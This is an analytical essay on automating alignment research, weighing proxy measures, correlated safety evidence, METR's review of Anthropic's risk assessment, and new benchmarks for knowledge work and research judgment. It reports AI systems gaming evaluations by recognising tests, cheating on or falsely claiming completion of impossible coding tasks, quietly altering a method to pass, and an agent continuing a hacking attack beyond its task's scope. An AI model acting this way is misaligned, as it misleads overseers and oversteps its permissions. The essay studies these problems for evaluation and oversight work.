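Measuring alignment directly would mean giving a model a real chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it did. Researchers use proxies instead. They test whether a model answers honestly, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or experiment on "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave. Making models more capable is easier, because the ability researchers want is usually close to something they can measure. They train a model, score it, adjust the training and repeat.

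A proxy for safety can improve without the model becoming safer. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. Some of their apparent safety may have come from recognising the test. Similarly, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies publish alignment benchmarks, outsiders can hardly tell whether training improved the model or taught it to game the benchmarks.

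The claim that people judge such evidence badly is harder to establish. Bowkis and colleagues support it mainly with the history of science, but examples like the aether do not show how often alignment researchers misread an honesty test. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that there is little reason to assume the judgments are good. Kahneman and Klein argue that trusting expert intuition requires a regular environment and quick, clear feedback, and both are mostly missing here.

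Physicists could correct their mistake about the aether because experiments on light are safe to repeat. Bowkis and colleagues think that repeated attempts correct errors less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. A further problem in alignment is that the observation that shows a hypothesis is wrong may be a disaster. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, suggests that a lack of tasks with safe feedback could make alignment research slower to automate than capabilities research.

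Researchers do get some feedback from smaller failures. Großmann describes METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the attack went beyond the intended scope of its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators could learn a lot from this, partly because the agent had written down its reasoning.

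Bowkis and colleagues accept that this often makes misalignment in current models easy to catch. Their fourth premise is most plausible for a model that is more capable than its supervisors and no longer reveals its intentions. Small failures help people anticipate large ones only if the two are similar.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also misread proxies, so the argument against automation needs some reason to think AI would do worse. Bowkis and colleagues offer several.

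Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes 80 calculation errors and 20 bad assumptions, and reviewers catch 90% of the calculation errors but only 20% of the bad assumptions. They catch 76 of the 100 errors. If training then eliminates each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, eight calculation errors and 16 bad assumptions remain. At the same rates, reviewers will catch only about ten of these 24.

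In this invented example, training still helps, because it cuts the number of errors that escape review from 24 to about 14. But reviewers now miss most of the errors that remain, so a clean review is weaker evidence that the work is sound. The result would be worse if training also taught the agent to make bad assumptions sound more convincing.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test to the model. A reviewer might not think to check the filename, because a person would probably not make this mistake. It is easy to fix once noticed, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and a reviewer would have much more trouble finding that kind of leak.

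Agents can also produce studies faster than people can read them. Later, agents may invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect every study that relied on it. Solutions for very advanced AI may depend on arguments that no person can follow, in which case human review would add little.

Current models make errors when they report their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Developers have released stronger models since, and impossible tasks are designed to provoke this behaviour, so the figures do not show how often agents mislead people in ordinary research. They also include only errors that testers caught.

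Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-written alignment research than in human work. In some areas they could miss more in human work, as they did in physics, where GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed mistakes in experts' solutions. An AI reviewer that misses different errors than people do could usefully supplement human review.

### Ten studies with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Each study leaves some uncertainty, and the studies may share assumptions, methods or training data that could make them all misleading. Human reviewers may share biases too.

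A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose researchers begin with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. They then run ten studies, and each reassuring result halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the final odds are

0.25 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024

This is a probability of about 0.02%. But if all ten studies rest on one assumption and provide only as much evidence as a single study, the odds fall only to 0.125, and the chance of danger is still about 11%.

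Real evidence would usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a safe model always passes, and the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case any model would pass all ten studies. A dangerous model would then pass all ten with a probability of 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101. Multiplying the initial odds by this figure gives the results below.

| How the ten studies are related | Remaining chance of danger |
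|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02% |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw | 0.3% |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | 2.5% |
| Together worth one study | 11% |

If there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw, a thousand more of the same kind would leave the risk at about 2.4%. A single study that did not depend on the shared assumption could halve it. Automated researchers are very good at producing more studies, but an eleventh study from the same agents, with the same assumptions, may add almost no evidence.

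Some shared flaws are easy to find, such as two papers' use of the same technique, but others become important only when a model changes. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible could fail at once. Asking an agent to select the few most important studies would simplify the calculation, but the result would then depend on the agent's judgment. Engineers who assess the safety of other systems have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think these methods could help, though people would still have to think of the dependencies first.

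### METR's review of a real assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an overall safety assessment. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, covers February to July, and raises its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic bases this rating on eight claims about its models' abilities, their alignment and the company's safeguards. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the current models' training, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" in two of these four claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two, so its combined conclusion is stronger than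 any one of them.

The four lines of evidence make a stronger conclusion reasonable if they are fairly independent, but they may share a weakness. If models recognise tests and behave better during them, Anthropic's test results for current models will look too good, and its experience with earlier models may too. Anthropic lists this possibility among the assessment's limitations, and METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The August report also contains Claude's review of the assessment, which may be useful but is hardly independent of the other evidence.

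In October, METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they kept all their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

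There is therefore agreement on "low" but not on the reasons for it. Testers can check limited ability more directly than good intentions, for example by giving a model a difficult attack and seeing whether it fails, although a model might hide what it can do. But limited ability becomes a weaker reason for confidence as models become more capable. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the rest of Anthropic's evidence would not be enough to replace it.

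In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on Anthropic's earlier claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR based its agreement mostly on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In both cases, a correct-looking conclusion would have been weak evidence of how well the company had reasoned.

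### Whether to delegate anyway

If human researchers refused to delegate this work to AI, they would still have to make the hard judgments themselves, perhaps with less evidence and less time. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith points out that people are slow and that few of them can do this work. If alignment needs a great deal of labour quickly, they may not manage it by themselves. Carlsmith therefore proposes the intermediate goal of safely automating alignment research at the level of the best human experts, which does not require superhuman AI.

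This is a strong reply to anyone who compares AI with a perfect researcher. Bowkis and colleagues make a narrower comparison, between automated research and human research with its usual faults, but they do not estimate how many more errors automation would cause or how much useful research it would add. A company might reasonably accept somewhat worse studies if it got a hundred times as many, provided it did not treat them as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

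Another reply is that skill may carry over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. For example, developers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. It might, because both tasks require understanding what makes models behave honestly. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may mainly learn to predict the results of bad tests. Researchers would also need a way to judge its new tests to tell whether the skill had carried over.

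Models' skill at writing is weaker evidence for this kind of transfer than it may seem. Writing has no exact test of quality, but people can recognise good writing and train models directly on their preferences. The famous proofs of 2026 are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because people can check proofs. Good evidence would be a model trained only on checkable work that then made sound judgments of a kind people usually get wrong.

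Developers could also improve the supervision itself through scalable oversight, methods that help people supervise work they cannot fully judge unaided. Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that checking work is easier than producing it, including in academic research and alignment research in particular. In one method, called debate, two models argue about a claim until a person has to judge only the step on which they disagree.

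Splitting a question into smaller ones could help a reviewer considerably. To judge whether an experiment shows that a model is safe, a reviewer might ask whether the code ran as described, whether the result held when someone repeated it, and whether the experiment resembled real use. The first two questions are fairly clear-cut. The third still requires judgment, but it may be easier to answer than the original question.

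Combining the answers is harder. In a debate, the parts form a logical argument, so a person who finds one false step can reject the conclusion. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and errors in its parts may be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues know of no oversight method that handles this well, so these methods seem more likely to catch a flawed study than a flawed combination of sound ones.

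Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical alignment research than about conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* compares empirical work to normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Much of the disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is about whether the last step of an experiment, deciding what the result implies about a more capable model, is normal science or conceptual research. If it is conceptual, Carlsmith's reason for optimism doesn't apply to that step, and even empirical alignment research depends on the kind of judgment that Carlsmith trusts least.

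Leike has long expected people to hand over the hardest tasks last. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview recorded when he worked at OpenAI, he imagined giving AI one type of task after another while researchers concentrated on the rest. For a very large increase in output, he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of tasks. If people kept 1% of the work and AI did everything else instantly, output could rise at most 100-fold. At that rate, a reviewer who used to spend ten hours on each study would have six minutes. The company would have to accept a smaller increase or let AI do much of the reviewing too.

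Other critics reject the programme's goal. Großmann argues that nobody can reliably certify a complex AI system as aligned in every situation it might meet. Human values differ and change, so there is no single target, and a finite number of tests can't generally settle how a system will behave in an unlimited range of situations. For some kinds of system, no general procedure could decide the question even in principle. These limits would apply whether people or agents did the checking.

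These are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, so they do not show that a particular model is impossible to assess. An overall safety assessment also aims for a probability rather than a guarantee. The argument therefore gives more reason to distrust claims to have solved alignment once and for all than to stop using AI to study it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Großmann quotes, takes the more drastic position that AI development should stop until someone has solved alignment. This would rule out the step-by-step plan, because each round requires a more capable agent than the last. Großmann disagrees with the institute too, because it treats alignment as a problem that people can solve once and then move on from.

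### Judgments without an agreed standard

Alignment benchmarks leave out some skills whose results researchers could eventually check, such as noticing a flaw in an experiment, choosing a useful measure of success, and predicting whether a result will hold for another model. In June, METR (2026) saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in the agents' training data.

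Other judgments have no agreed standard, even for people. Researchers have not settled how strongly a weaker model's good behaviour should count as evidence about a stronger one, or how to combine results that may share a flaw. Cotra writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Evidence about research speed can be almost as hard to interpret. When METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

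Experts' track records will not settle these questions soon. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that each new model is dangerous at 0.02% when it is really 11%, and that every dangerous model would cause an obvious disaster. There would still be a 31% chance (0.89¹⁰) that ten releases would cause no disaster, and the assessor would appear to have been right every time. A benchmark could measure how often a model's safety assessments match those of human experts, but nobody yet knows how good the experts' assessments are.

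## Evaluations that test more of the work

Many of the abilities that benchmarks leave out are easier to test than safety assessment, and designers have begun to build tests for some of them. They first need a clear account of what existing benchmarks cover. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that every benchmark report four things:

1. **Represented activity:** the kind of work that the task stands for.
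2. **Tested setting:** the materials, tools and role the model gets, and the point in the workflow where the task starts.
3. **Required work product:** what the work must leave behind for the next person or system.
4. **Evaluated result:** the part of that product that the score checks.

They list 18 kinds of activity, including analysis, inspection, troubleshooting, advising and record-keeping. They made the list by using software to group more than 8,000 O*NET task statements, then reviewing the groups by hand. The activities recur across occupations, so a lawyer's task and an accountant's task may both be inspection. The list has no separate activity for choosing what to work on, although "administration" includes planning and allocating resources.

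Comparing the product a task requires with the result the benchmark evaluates shows what a score omits. Hua and colleagues call an omission an evaluation gap if the task's instructions or the benchmark's own claims require what was left out. They call it a scope boundary if only wider professional practice requires it, in which case the score remains valid for the benchmark's claims.

They found gaps in all three benchmarks they examined. OfficeQA Pro is meant to test reasoning grounded in US Treasury documents, but one of its questions, about defence spending, is graded only on the final number, so a model that had memorised the number would get full marks. In a GDPval task, the model designs a tool for assessing the risk posed by applicants for federal grants. The request requires the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the public rubric does not check whether it does. Sign-off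 and archiving, which a real grants office would need, are outside the task's scope.

The clearest gap was in APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark. One task is to upload a list of users to a storage service. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts: one uploaded five dummy users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, but one added check caught them all. After reading the test code, the team concluded that a solution could alter the source data and still pass on 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type. They confirmed this for two of the tasks by running faulty scripts.

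The scheme helps less with problem finding. Few benchmarks claim to test this ability, so the scheme would usually classify its omission as a scope boundary, and readers would still know nothing about the ability.

### Requests with something missing

A simple way to extend a benchmark is to remove information from its tasks. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, making the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. They ran five models in four software setups, three times per version, for 20,160 runs of up to five minutes each.

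Unclear goals reduced the share of tasks completed by 57 percentage points. Unclear rules reduced it by only two points, but they reduced compliance with the rules by 73 points. This test can mislead because it penalises a model for breaking rules it wasn't told about. A sensible person might guess that a password file was off limits, but other rules are impossible to guess, so the 73-point drop reflects both poor judgment and ignorance of the rules.

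Nobody answered the models' questions in that experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of asking from each model's results on the complete version. They found that answers could help the models finish much of the work they had left incomplete but would not prevent most rule violations.

*LHAW* (2026) describes a test in which models can ask a user questions. On one set of programming tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate over three attempts by 22 points, to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing. Scoring only success would reward a model for asking about everything. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, therefore scores the questions too. An assistant booking a table should work out the user's usual restaurant from past orders, but it has to ask how many people are coming. It loses marks if it skips a necessary question or asks one it could have answered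 itself.

Designers can have a language model play the user so that they don't have to hire people for every run. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. A simulated client who has the full specification may also answer a vague question more precisely than a real client could.

### Simulated workplaces

Other evaluations simulate a whole office. In TheAgentCompany, described in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), language models play colleagues that an agent can message for help. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) uses 50 workplace scenarios that change while the agent works, each with two to six tasks. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 35%, though much stronger models have appeared since.

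Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, go further by having the agent find the tasks itself. They simulated six months at a company. On a given day, an agent reads one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files, lists the work the employee owes, and then does it. The 120 tasks are mixed in with requests the employee has already answered and requests to other people.

The benchmark scores finding tasks and doing them separately. Recall is the share of the tasks the employee owes that the agent finds, and precision is the share of the agent's listed tasks that the employee owes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall result, with 95% recall, 91% precision and an average score of 0.74 out of 1 on the tasks it found. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the tasks but came seventh overall, because on 41% of those it attempted, it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked.

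Nobody replies in this simulation, so stopping to ask usually lowers a model's score. A model that *iPrefBench* would reward for a good question could do badly here, and either score would be a poor guide to how it would behave with a manager who answers messages. Needless work also does not lower a model's score on the graded tasks. Grok 4.7 reopened an average of 68 finished requests per run and still came fourth.

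Chen and colleagues conclude that finding work and doing it are distinct abilities, because precision was only weakly correlated with performance on the tasks (r = 0.27). But recall was more strongly correlated with performance (r = 0.65), so the models that found more of the work also tended to do it better. Both correlations are rough estimates because they are based on only 17 models.

The hardest part of building such a test is making thousands of simulated records consistent. Once the simulator works, designers can create new companies and score agents without human graders. However, somebody in the simulation has already created each obligation, often by asking for the work. The agent has to notice work that is owed, which is easier than noticing a problem that nobody in the company has recognised.

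Most simulations also end when the task does. *MiniCorp* (2026) points out that even benchmarks as realistic as GDPval and APEX-Agents evaluate single deliverables, with no lasting company in which an early mistake could cause trouble later. It describes one alternative in which an agent has to keep a firm in business for 132 months inside an abstract financial model. That tests long-term consequences but leaves out most of the detail of office work.

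### Finished research projects

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing research judgment on projects that people have completed. Testers would give an agent the notes, code and meeting records up to some point, ask it to continue, and compare it with human researchers. Such records contain dead ends and half-finished files that an invented task rarely has.

Anthropic tried a version of this and described it in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model then judged each answer against the researcher's actual step. According to saanyaojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, the judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

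The comparison favoured the models. As *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* explains, the judge could see how the session had turned out, so it knew that the researcher's step had gone badly. The model's suggestion might have gone badly too, but nobody had tried it.

The choice of moments matters even more. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, according to a wiki summary, *anthropic recursive self improvement*. If one research decision in ten were a wrong turn, a model that improved on 64% of wrong turns and 20% of other decisions would improve on about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). It could still be very useful if the researcher could tell when to follow its advice.

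*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, November 2026) consists of 75 tasks built from recruited researchers' own projects. An agent gets the project's files as they were when the researcher made a particular request, including old drafts and failed attempts. The team grades the agent's work against a hidden checklist that any valid solution can pass. They did not use the original outcome as the answer key because later conversation often showed that it had fallen short.

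One task was to repair a program so that it could resume training a model. Two attempts got the training running. The first met all 20 requirements, while the second quietly changed how the method measured distance and labelled its data, and met only 16. Someone who checked only whether the program ran would have accepted both.

GPT-6.1 Sol met every requirement on 66% of tasks, at about $2.17 per run, and Opus 5.5 did so on 57%. Three weaker models passed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the explicit request and general professional standards, but 28 to 40% when it also included requirements from earlier decisions and the project's files.

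Part of that drop occurs because a longer checklist is harder to complete. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each requirement, it will meet all of eight requirements 66% of the time but all of sixteen only 44% of the time. But the longer checklist also separated the models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 were within half a point of each other on the narrow checks but almost 12 points apart on the full list.

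ARE-bench is a better test of whether agents respect a project's history than of whether they can choose its direction. The researcher's request specifies the agent's next task, and a summary lists the earlier decisions that still apply. Lin and colleagues also report none of the human scores that Bowkis and colleagues' proposal requires.

### Work that only specialists can judge

People who supervise AI on work they can't judge can't tell how often they are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such supervision on tasks that specialists can judge but non-specialists cannot. For example, people without medical training could assess a model's readings of heart scans, first alone and then with critiques from another model. Cardiologists would supply the correct verdicts. If the critiques raised the non-specialists' accuracy from 60% to 80%, they would be a promising aid to supervision.

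This design requires specialists' time and works only if their verdicts are right. A method that raises novices to the level of cardiologists might not help when the cardiologists are wrong too, and supervisors of very advanced AI could face questions that experts also get wrong.

The TASTE benchmark provides experienced safety researchers' preferences between research proposals, which such a study could use. But it tests whether models share those preferences, not whether novices can supervise models better with help. Anthropic explains that the team looked for cases where people agree, because disagreement makes the correct answer unclear. This makes the scores easier to interpret but removes some of the ambiguity involved in comparing proposals. Script concordance tests keep the disagreement, though their scoring can reward caution.

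Bowkis and colleagues also propose having non-specialists and agents work together on research problems that specialists have already solved, while varying how the teams divide and review the work. Their other proposal is to test whether agents can predict events that depend on one another. If one storm could cause two flight delays, an agent that treated the delays as independent would be a poor choice for combining safety studies that share assumptions. Predicting flight delays well would be weaker evidence that an agent could combine such studies, because the dependencies between safety studies are much harder to see.

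### Trials in working teams

A trial in a real workplace can test abilities that nobody has listed. A company could randomly give AI agents to half of its teams for six months, then compare how much work each group finished, how many mistakes clients found and how many clients stayed. If the work depended on clients' unspoken preferences, the results would reflect that. METR's randomised trials with software developers were a smaller version of this, because they randomised single tasks rather than whole teams.

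Such trials need many teams. Suppose output across similar teams has a standard deviation of 30%, and AI raises output by 20%. With ten teams in each group, the standard error of the difference would be 0.3 × √(2/10), or about 13 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss the effect. It would need about 36 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The results of a workplace trial would also soon be out of date, given how quickly models have improved on the Remote Labor Index. A trial that found no benefit would not show whether the agents had misunderstood clients, made technical errors or annoyed their colleagues. Hua and colleagues add that workplace studies provide direct evidence about the organisations they cover, but that more evidence is needed to apply the findings elsewhere.

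Observing ordinary use takes less effort. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people usually decided what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This pattern of use doesn't establish what Claude can do. Users may keep the planning because Claude plans badly, or because they never thought of handing it over.

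### Turning an analysis task into a search for problems

The example of the library with the long queue can show how scoring has to change when a test covers problem finding. Suppose a model's task in a benchmark is to calculate the average wait for each hour in March from the front desk's log, and to recommend when to add a second clerk. The answer key lists the averages and the busiest hours.

To test whether a model can find problems, the designer removes the question. The model gets all the library's records for the month, including the website's error log, invoices and emails, and may report up to five things that deserve the director's attention. No document mentions that the online renewal page is broken, but the desk log shows that visits to renew books tripled after 3 March, and the error log shows that the page stopped loading that day. The designer also adds false leads, such as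 a leak that staff have already repaired, and includes some months in which nothing is wrong.

The answer key is now a list of planted problems, and a model finds one by citing the right records. Suppose there are eight planted problems spread over twelve months:

| | Reports made | Planted problems found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 8 | 100% | 20% |
| Model B | 8 | 6 | 75% | 75% |

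If the test counted only discoveries, model A would score higher. A director who had to investigate 32 false alarms might well prefer model B, unless one of the two problems it missed was very serious. The designer therefore has to decide how much each problem matters and how many false alarms a discovery is worth, and library directors could reasonably disagree about both.

Now suppose one of model B's two false alarms is a real problem that the designer never noticed, such as a journal the library pays for twice. To find this out, the designer needs experienced librarians to review every unexpected report. After their review, model B's precision rises to 7/8, or 88%. But the designer can no longer calculate recall, because nobody knows how many other real problems the records contain.

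As with KWBench, the test could be repeated with a hint, such as an instruction to compare the two logs. This would show whether a model that missed the broken page had failed to notice the problem or was bad at reading logs.

### Specifying an ability and training for it

The library test accurately scores only the problems its designer already knew about. Research benchmarks have the same limit. *Into the Unknown* (2026) observes that they grade an agent's work against a standard that exists because a person has already done the work. Without such a standard, a reviewer has to judge the research directly. AI reviewers can do this cheaply, but a paper may persuade them even if nobody ran its experiments as described.

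Developers can also train models to do well on a published test. They could generate thousands of simulated libraries with planted faults and train a model to find them. The model's score would rise, and the model might get better at spotting broken web pages. But the score would be weaker evidence that the model could notice kinds of problems that no designer had thought to plant.

Tests also become outdated because models improve. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that completion rates on one workplace benchmark roughly doubled in two years, while the cost of a given completion rate fell a hundredfold. Some of that progress is probably real, since models have improved on many other tasks.

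Defenders of benchmarks can reply that each new test still measures something the last one missed, and the evidence supports them. ARE-bench revealed a difference between two models that narrower checks had missed. AutoBuddy showed that a model could find nearly all of an employee's work and then fail to finish much of it. Designers can therefore learn something useful about part of a profession without specifying all of it.

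The reply is a weaker defence of claims about whole professions, because good tests can keep shortening the list of known omissions without showing how many abilities nobody has thought to list. Workplace trials and specialists' judgments of finished work cover more of these unlisted abilities, but they are slow and reveal little about why a model failed. The two approaches work best together. For example, if a trial showed that teams using AI were losing clients, and interviews revealed that the agents never asked why a client wanted a report, designers could write a quick test for that weakness.

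Designers could also measure how much of the score gain on a published test reflects real improvement. They could write two equivalent versions, publish one and keep the other private for a year. If scores rose from 30% to 80% on the published version and from 30% to 70% on the private one, most of the improvement would be real. If the private score rose only to 35%, most of the published gain would have come from developers training their models for that particular test.
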